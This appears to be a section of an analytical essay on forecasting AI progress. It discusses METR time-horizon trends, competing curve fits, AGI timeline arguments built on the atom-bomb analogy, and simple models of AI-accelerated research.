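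METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the exponential growth is not built into the method.

### Seven months or three

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks:

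| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Other analysts get values between these. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives about 4.3 months under a standard exponential model.

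Much of the difference comes from the starting year, but some comes from the change in tasks. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper.

The seven-month trend can be tested on a model that came out after METR published it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour:

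- Doublings in a year: 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7
- Forecast for February 2026: 1 × 2^1.7 ≈ 3.3 hours

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The forecast was less than a third of that estimate and below the bottom of the interval. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have given about 11 hours, but a forecaster in early 2025 would have had to base that rate on very few models.

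### Why the chart runs out at 16 hours

To measure the limit of a model's abilities, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. The interval from 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, which is over a year of progress even at one doubling every four months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

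The human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Even at shorter lengths, a few results can greatly affect the fit. *How to game the METR plot* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

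The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every task's length, for instance, doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. The growth rate would change if, for example, METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

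Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the results closely matched METR's chart after rescaling. The steady rise therefore seems to be real, but the minutes on the axis may be misleading.

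### A forecast that the curve would flatten

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, challenged the exponential trend. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow down, was on 6 June 2025. This kind of S-curve is at half its final height at the inflection point. METR's old estimates for models from around that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the implied ceiling was between three and four hours.

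The next model released was well above the curve, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. METR's December 2025 estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already been a warning, although the estimate's confidence interval was wide enough to include the ceiling.

The S-curve had fitted past data much more closely than METR's exponential curve, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the S-curve had an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues had also chosen the curve that minimised errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors on a logarithmic scale. In minutes, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a one-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon, although it is proportionally far larger for the first. The shape of the S-curve therefore depended mostly on the few most recent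 models, which had the longest horizons. As in the hindcasts of cost curves, a close fit to past data did not ensure a good forecast.

METR gives a general reason to distrust such fits. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Anyone choosing a curve from these data alone faces the same difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models that give similar results for the past but very different forecasts.

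Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not claim to have made a rigorous forecast themselves. They considered continued exponential growth plausible. A later version of the paper has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Their other model is more useful for thinking about discoveries. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, so ability can keep growing as the first curve levels off if the second is still rising. In this model, the basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Growth would then slow unless someone made another breakthrough. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were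 still improving exponentially in November 2026. This is evidence against the predicted slowdown, but it covers only a few months.

Alexander compares the failed S-curve with repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off. He agrees that every exponential trend eventually ends, but he recommends assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(2 + 7), or 22 percent. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander himself identifies a change in the trend of time horizons in 2024. If the present trend is dated from then, it is only two years old and has a 50 percent chance of changing, in either direction, within another two.

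### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Experts who look at more than one curve have also underestimated AI. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made a set of forecasts for that year. Ten months before they were due, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated progress on its software benchmark.

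Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster than almost any extrapolation would have suggested. In this test, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The best AI systems scored about 3 percent in May 2025, and OpenAI's own table of results from September 2026 gives 95 percent. A forecaster in 2025 could have learned little from the score, because a system can score near zero whether it is far from solving the puzzles or quite close. Sceptics who treated the low score as a sign of great distance were therefore mistaken to rely on it.

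The best-known forecast that may have been too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive within about two years. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. In the scenario, by late 2026 AI can complete software tasks that take people months. Naam finds that AI actually succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. He concludes that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

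That factor overstates the forecast's error. The scenario used METR's scale, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled newcomer, and someone who knows the project may do the same work up to ten times faster. Its writers had warned that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly, and they have since revised their forecasts. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted, which a fixed conversion between the two scales can't explain.

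By another measure, progress may have been faster than the scenario predicted. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores on well-defined tasks had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to using AI in research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

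This evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence from the public version. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the change. But METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause.

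### What reasoning models did to the curves

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Developers train such a model by giving it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and adjusting it to reason more like the attempts that succeeded. The model also spends longer on each question. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that leading scores on a set of very difficult expert questions rose from about 5 to 25 percent between January and October 2025. It says that such improvements came largely without bigger training runs. A forecast based only on the growth of training computation would have missed much of the gain.

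Measures of overall ability also began rising faster at about this time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, around when METR's horizons began to grow faster. The index can't identify the cause. The preview of o1 came out five months after April 2024, so either the date of the change is imprecise, which is likely with so few leading models, or something else had already sped up progress.

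We can still use the index to estimate how much a new method might affect such a curve. After two years of growing 90 percent faster, the index was where the old trend would have put it after 3.8 years, so it was 1.8 years ahead. That lead is far too small for AI Impacts to have counted it as a discontinuity, but a goal four years away on the old trend would have arrived almost two years sooner.

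An index can therefore stay smooth even when a discovery occurs, if reasoning models count as one. Alexander thinks they changed the trend without overturning the existing approach, whereas Ge and colleagues treat them as a breakthrough that kept growth going after earlier gains had slowed. Both views can be right, because researchers had used step-by-step reasoning before o1, but training models to do it well was new. The index stayed fairly smooth because the gain was spread over several models and many benchmarks.

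Extending the index, like extending an envelope curve, assumes that new methods will keep coming at the old pace. For AI, this assumption has held well enough since 2019 that forecasts have erred mainly by predicting progress that was too slow. Cotra made the assumption explicit by including a growth rate for algorithms, although the rate she chose was too low. But the index can't be used to tell in advance whether useful methods will run out, or to set an upper limit on how much a new one could add.

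### A rising metric is not a date for AGI

Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to AGI, so METR's measure could reach a month on schedule without AGI existing. Similarly, nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to a given level of skill at chess. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that many readers misinterpreted METR's 2025 paper as confirming that AGI would arrive within five years.

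METR explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day. Employees know much more about their work than a newcomer does. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several factors of ten. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic test of success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that mistakes in METR's tasks usually carry little penalty, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion goes too far if it means that the trend is uninformative, since a system that couldn't do even short, tidy tasks would be a much less likely candidate for AGI.

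If some value of the horizon did correspond to AGI, uncertainty about that value would matter less than one might expect. Raising the threshold tenfold takes 3.3 more doublings:

| Doubling time | Delay if the threshold is 10 times higher | Delay if it is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | 23 months | 5.8 years |

These delays assume that the trend continues to the higher threshold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty for AI must stay the same for longer tasks, so the curve could become unusually flat or steep beyond the present range.

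Not every ability has to improve along with the horizon. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations, which included work that takes more judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful.

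## The atom-bomb analogy against early and late AGI dates

People who argue about when AGI will arrive often turn to the atom bomb, because the date can't be predicted from a benchmark. Those who doubt early dates and those who doubt late ones both cite the fact that almost nobody foresaw fission, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

### The argument against early dates

This argument has four steps:

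1. Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what present AI methods can do.
2. AGI needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet.
3. Therefore rising scores do not show when AGI will arrive.
4. Therefore AGI is not a few years away.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth follows only if the missing idea will take many years to find or to turn into AGI. Similarly, not knowing when you will find a lost key doesn't mean the search will take all day.

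Several prominent researchers accept the second step. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", meaning by making large language models bigger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and the field is now back in an age of research. Sceptics disagree about how much is missing. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

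AI needs far more experience than people do, which is one reason to think an idea is missing. The Transformer article's writer passed her driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation, and it still sometimes drives in circles. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a learner driver has already spent years learning how objects move, with a brain that evolution shaped for the purpose. But language models also stop learning from experience once their training ends, whereas a new employee keeps learning.

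Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, doubts that language models alone can invent anything truly new. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines them with explicit networks of concepts. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. The Transformer writer and her editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration does not show that either system can invent something new, but it illustrates how hard it is to test whether present methods lack this ability.

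People can believe an idea is missing without believing it is far off. LeCun started AMI Labs to pursue his own approach, and the company has raised over $1 billion with no plans to earn revenue. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on learning by trial and error, has raised a similar amount for Ineffable Intelligence. Their investors probably would not have invested this much if they expected to wait fifty years.

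### How long a missing idea might take

In his post on new paradigms, Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule he also uses to guess how long AI's rapid improvement will last. If n years have passed since the last big idea, the chance of another within the next m years is m/(m + n). Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years before he wrote:

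- Chance of an equally important idea within 3 years: 3/(3 + 9) = 25 percent
- Chance within 9 years: 9/(9 + 9) = 50 percent

He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of discovering an idea that important reaches 25 percent after a little over five years and 50 percent after sixteen. He therefore thinks that even someone who believes AGI needs a breakthrough of this size should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 or 2031. Those dates are about as early as those of people who expect language models to become AGI without such a breakthrough.

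This calculation is more optimistic than it looks, because it is Davidson's formula with a first-year chance of 100 percent. Davidson thought even Laplace's 50 percent was far too high for AGI. A high value is easier to defend for new paradigms, because researchers have already found several of them and have never built AGI. But Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries has a 43-year gap before 2010. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast, which should offset the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas.

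Alexander also assumes that the next big idea will be the one AGI needs. If only one in three ideas of that size would lead to AGI, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and leads to AGI is about 8 percent, not 25. He also allows almost no time for development. The transformer took five years to become ChatGPT, and he attributes that delay mostly to building up computing power that companies now have. If the next idea also took five years, his 25 percent dates would move to 2034 and 2036.

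Finally, he argues that AI companies have little reason to pursue new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would continue at the old rate. This assumes that one of those proposals would work. Physicists in 1936 also had several proposals for releasing atomic energy, including better proton beams and Szilard's chain reactions in light elements, and all of them failed.

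Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 percent, according to Transformer. A forecaster can combine such a figure with an estimate of the wait. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving within five years if no idea is missing. If one is missing, Lindy's law gives a 36 percent chance of finding it within five years, and suppose that half the time it comes early enough for someone to build AGI by then:

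- No idea missing: 0.50 × 0.40 = 20 percent
- One idea missing: 0.50 × 0.36 × 0.50 = 9 percent
- Total: 29 percent

With these invented inputs, the possibility that an idea is missing lowers the chance from 40 to 29 percent. Someone certain that an idea is missing would get 18 percent. To get close to zero, that person would also have to believe the idea will be unusually hard to find.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters who extrapolate from AI's present abilities usually underestimate it. He accepts that extrapolation often works well for tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but not for tasks it can't do at all. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could set out in rules. Deep learning then produced systems that perform many tasks even though no one understands their internal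 calculations. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

These examples all come from forecasters who expected too little, and someone could make an equally selective list of forecasters who expected too much. But Erdil also offers another method that starts from the difficulty of the task. The human brain's resources are enough for any mental task a person can do. He puts its computing rate at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person has used about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Developers can already afford that much computation, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

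Evolution found such an algorithm, and Erdil uses the physical limits on useful computation to argue that it needed no more than 10⁴⁵ operations to do so. He estimates that people have so far spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI, and that the total will grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each remaining factor of ten:

- Starting from 10³⁰: 3/(45 − 30) = 20 percent
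- Starting from 10²⁶: 3/(45 − 26) ≈ 16 percent

He halves the 20 percent to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation than a brain does.

Like Davidson's calculation, this one gives a probability for a discovery without describing the discovery. It also depends just as heavily on an assumption nobody can check, about how much computation evolution's search took. If that search took no more than 10⁴⁰ operations, the first figure would be 30 percent instead of 20. The calculation also counts all computation spent on AI as a search for better algorithms, although companies use much of it to train and run systems whose design they have already chosen.

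### The argument against late dates

The opposite use of the bomb runs like this:

1. Leading experts dismissed atomic energy and powered flight a few years before they arrived.
2. The experts couldn't see how to do it, and people can be in that position whether a goal is two years away or fifty.
3. Experts who now put AGI decades away are in the same position.
4. Therefore their opinion does not show that AGI is decades away.
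5. Therefore AGI is probably near.

Ord and Yudkowsky both use the physicists to argue against confident denials, which requires only the first four steps. Yudkowsky explains the second step in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He grants that people who said flight was fifty years away were sometimes right, because they had also said it when flight really was fifty years away. But he argues that being right felt the same to them as being wrong, and that in both cases they were reporting that they did not know how to do it.

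The fifth step does not follow, and a calculation shows how far off it is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years before hearing any experts. Suppose also that experts dismiss 80 percent of technologies that are less than five years away and 95 percent of those that are further off:

- Near, and dismissed: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 percent
- Far, and dismissed: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent
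- Chance that AGI is near, given that experts dismiss it: 8 ÷ (8 + 85.5) ≈ 8.6 percent

The dismissal lowers the forecast, but only slightly, and Yudkowsky would expect the effect to be small. It could raise the forecast only if experts dismissed technologies more often when the technologies were close than when they were far off, and the cases of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright don't show that.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why experts may predict dates that are too late. One is that progress depends on the people who know most, while most experts have only average knowledge. By late 1942 Fermi knew that his pile was nearly ready, but a physicist outside the project could still have thought a chain reaction was decades away. The other is that experts judge difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years pass before one graduate student can do in a week anything that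 the whole field of neural networks could barely do at the start of that period, and the most common answer was five. The poll was informal, and he didn't know the respondents' qualifications. But an expert who ignores improvements in tools will tend to overestimate how long the work will take.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scores of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences that require the reader to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60 percent, and within months a paper reported up to 70 percent. The Winograd prediction had not yet failed when Yudkowsky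 wrote, but he concluded that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years have no basis for making such predictions about the next ten.

The same test applies to people who give early dates, since anyone who knows enough to expect AGI in three years should be able to say what AI will do within one year. Yudkowsky does not claim to know this. He thinks people can rarely predict such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead, and that good forecasters probably said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along.

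### Foreseeing a technology without its date

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar position in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They consider the eventual arrival of smarter-than-human AI an "easy call" and its date a "hard call". Their example is the warning about nuclear weapons that Szilard drafted in 1939. He knew that such weapons were probably coming, but he could not have predicted that the first would be ready to test in six years.

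This is a fair description of Szilard's position, but he had better evidence than the comparison implies. By 1939 experiments had found the neutrons that a chain reaction needs, whereas in 1934 he was still hoping that a suitable element existed. Whether it is easy to predict that AGI will be built depends on whether today's evidence is more like Szilard's in 1939 or in 1934. The bomb's date also became easier to predict as the work progressed. By 1943 people inside the project could estimate it usefully, so even if nobody can date a technology now, someone may be able to before it arrives.

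Yudkowsky and Soares also cite forecasts of AI that turned out too cautious. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. These forecasts are better evidence for early dates than anything the physicists said in the 1930s, because they concern AI itself. They suggest that recent forecasters reacted too slowly to progress, though the revised forecasts may be wrong too.

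Their example from aviation is weaker. They say Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that flight would take a thousand years, but Wright himself recalled saying fifty. In 1903, about two months before the first flight, the *New York Times* suggested that a machine that could really fly might take mathematicians and mechanics from one to ten million years. It reasoned that if evolution needed a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly easily, or ten thousand for one with no wings, a machine would need far longer. This was a kind of extrapolation, and it failed because the writer applied the pace of evolution to engineering, a completely different process.

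Yudkowsky and Soares draw a practical conclusion that does not depend on a date. In his earlier essay, Yudkowsky makes this point with a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing immediately. The comparison gives a reason to prepare even if AGI is far off, but no evidence about when it will arrive.

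### The 2021 debate about abruptness

Yudkowsky defended a stronger use of the atom-bomb analogy in a September 2021 online discussion with Cotra and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and nearly every other technology, and he thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano considered the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible", a case in which someone could spend about $100 billion for a chance at a decisive military advantage.

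Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing mainly about how abruptly AI would advance, not when. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains Christiano's prediction in terms of world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected it to double over a four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, but gave about a one in three chance of a faster change.

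Yudkowsky said that anyone could make even the bomb look like business as usual by choosing the right measure, such as destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry. Christiano answered that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other technology, but far less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money, and the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. Christiano thought that after a few more years and tens of billions more, nuclear weapons were significantly better than conventional ones per dollar, "but not totally insane". AI Impacts' estimates support both of them, since they show no clear jump in explosive power per dollar in 1945 but an enormous one in explosive power per unit of weight.

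They disagreed in the same way about Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, a later system, was about five years ahead of the earlier trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the unit, handicap stones, with hindsight to make the progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the trend came from a graph made in 2014, and then redid the calculation in Elo points, the usual rating of players' strength:

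- Earlier progress: about 200 points a year
- AlphaZero's lead over the best system of 2012: about 3,200 points
- Time this would take at the earlier rate: 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years
- Lead over the trend about five years later: 16 − 5 = 11 years

He lowered this to about ten years to account for faster computers and a testing method that exaggerates differences between strong systems. His estimate had doubled during the conversation, but ten years is still tiny compared with the thousands of years by which the bomb beat its trend.

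Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a second example of an abrupt invention. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was important, and that this was closely related to why so few people had worked on it. He thought a technology already known to be valuable attracts an industry, which finds most of the easy improvements and makes progress steadier. He considered deep learning a typical example of such an industry. Yudkowsky thought of AGI as a single invention, and said that world output looks smooth mainly because it adds up so many different things.

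Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to be different even from nuclear weapons, which weakens the analogy. If AGI is unlike every earlier technology, the bomb shows only that one very abrupt advance has happened. Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky made no short-term predictions that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky had once put a similar test to the panel.

### Where the bomb and AGI differ

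In his account of the debate, Alexander warns against "reference class tennis," in which each side answers one comparison with another. One side says AI will be fast because it is an invention like the atom bomb, and the other says it will be slow because it is an invention like the computer. He jokes that AI might also be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. The bomb is a useful comparison only insofar as it resembles AGI in ways that affect when AGI arrives.

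The bomb needed a new source of energy, but nobody has identified anything about AGI that requires new physics, since brains run on the physics we know. Many people think AGI needs a new learning algorithm, but that gap could be small enough for several ordinary improvements to close. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky thinks there is one, which Alexander describes as a "secret sauce" to true intelligence, but Yudkowsky can't say what it is.

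Theory also played a larger part in developing the bomb than it does in AI. Physicists could calculate the energy in a kilogram of uranium before anyone had built a bomb. If Anyone Builds It observes that people can only find out what a new AI system can do by running it. In this respect AI is more like the steam engine, which people used for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits its efficiency. Because its builders relied on trial and error, they improved it gradually. A similar lack of theory makes a single leap in AI less likely, but also means that nobody can work out how much further AI has to go.

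The brain also shows that general intelligence is possible, and it sets a rough upper limit on the resources required. The bomb had no comparable proof. Before 1939 nobody could point to a fission chain reaction, and physicists took the survival of uranium ore as evidence against one. However, the brain does not show when AGI will be built. People had always been able to watch birds fly, but they did not build an aeroplane until 1903.

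The search for AGI also involves far more people. A few small groups were bombarding uranium with neutrons in the mid-1930s, whereas AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) counts hundreds of thousands of people working in AI. More people should find a missing idea sooner, which favours earlier dates. But they have probably also tried most of the easy ideas already, so any idea still missing is more likely to be hard, which favours later dates. We don't know which effect is larger.

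Secrecy can hide how close a technology is, as it hid the atom bomb from most of the world until Hiroshima. According to AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, secrecy on that scale is impossible in AI because so many people in private companies know how the systems work. A 2025 estimate in the newsletter put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Companies can still keep results to themselves for a while, as Anthropic did when it withheld evidence from the public version of METR's investigation. An outsider's forecast might therefore miss several months of progress, which matters much more if AGI is one year away than if it is thirty years away.

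The clearest difference between AGI and the atom bomb is that AI has had useful partial versions. Alexander points out that there was no "slightly worse nuke" to warn people of the first one. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected much the same of AI. He thought that GPT-3, then the leading language model, had very few uses because it was not quite right or complete, and compared it to a self-driving car that can handle only 99 percent of situations. He said that someone with 95 percent of the technology for an artificial bacterium would not get even 10 percent of its effect. But language models have become useful well before becoming AGI, and Transformer now describes them as able to carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision. Forecasters therefore have a record of partial successes to study, which nobody had for fission weapons. An abrupt last step could still follow a long period of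 useful products.

Yudkowsky's main example of such a step is human evolution. The number of neurons in the brain grew about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and about fourfold again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to science and cities. Humans and chimpanzees have been separate for about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Alexander calculates that the same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year.

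Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, so their descendants could improve at it very quickly once it started to matter. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products but no sales department. Its sales leap when it creates one, but only because it neglected something obvious for years. AI companies have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should have left fewer such gains unused. This is a good reason to expect a less abrupt change than in evolution, although AI companies can still miss an idea that nobody has thought of.

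Everyone could tell when the first atom bomb had gone off. The newsletter AI Snake Oil calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI, because there is no level of ability at which AI suddenly becomes important. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Two people can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether AGI will exist. The newsletter's broader claim is that AGI will have no immediate impact, based on how slowly businesses adopted electricity and computers. That claim would be less convincing if AI could do much of the work of adoption itself.

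### Whether AI can speed up the search

AI may help researchers find the ideas needed to build AGI, whereas TNT did not help physicists discover fission. If so, forecasters can't use the past rate of discovery to estimate how long the next discovery will take. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and describes this as its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

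Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with computer chips. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every year and a half. He sees no reason why the next doubling should still take that long if minds like theirs ran a million times faster. A millionth of a year and a half is 47 seconds, but nobody expects new chips that quickly, because factories and experiments would not run any faster. How much AI speeds up discovery therefore depends on how much of the work it can't do.

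Suppose AI makes part of the research process ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If half the work speeds up, a project that used to take 100 days takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, which is 1.8 times faster overall. The same calculation can be applied to Alexander's nine-year median wait for an idea as important as the transformer:

| Share of research that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Median wait |
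|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 9 years |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 5 years |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 2.5 years |
| 95 percent | 6.9 | 1.3 years |

Even the first speed-up would bring the expected discovery four years closer, but only if AI sped up the search for new ideas and not just the writing of code. AI Snake Oil lists obstacles including limits on computing power, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. If AI made it easier to try variations on those ideas, it could speed up improvements to current methods without bringing a discovery any closer.

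METR's findings are consistent with this. It credited AI with most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's scores on well-defined tasks. Designing evaluations took more judgment, and METR's researchers did not find the ones that AI models designed useful. AI therefore seems to be speeding up the kind of progress that already appears on a chart, but it is much less clear that it is helping with other kinds.

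A single speed-up would also be different from a cycle in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and every doubling makes research twice as fast but the next doubling 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long as the one before:

- Successive doublings: 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months, and so on
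- Total time for any number of doublings: less than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

On paper, AI's ability would grow without limit within four years, though something else, such as a shortage of chips, would stop it first. If each doubling made research only 1.2 times as fast, each would take 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as long as the last, and progress would slow down even with AI's help. People who expect an explosion and people who don't disagree largely about whether each doubling speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one.

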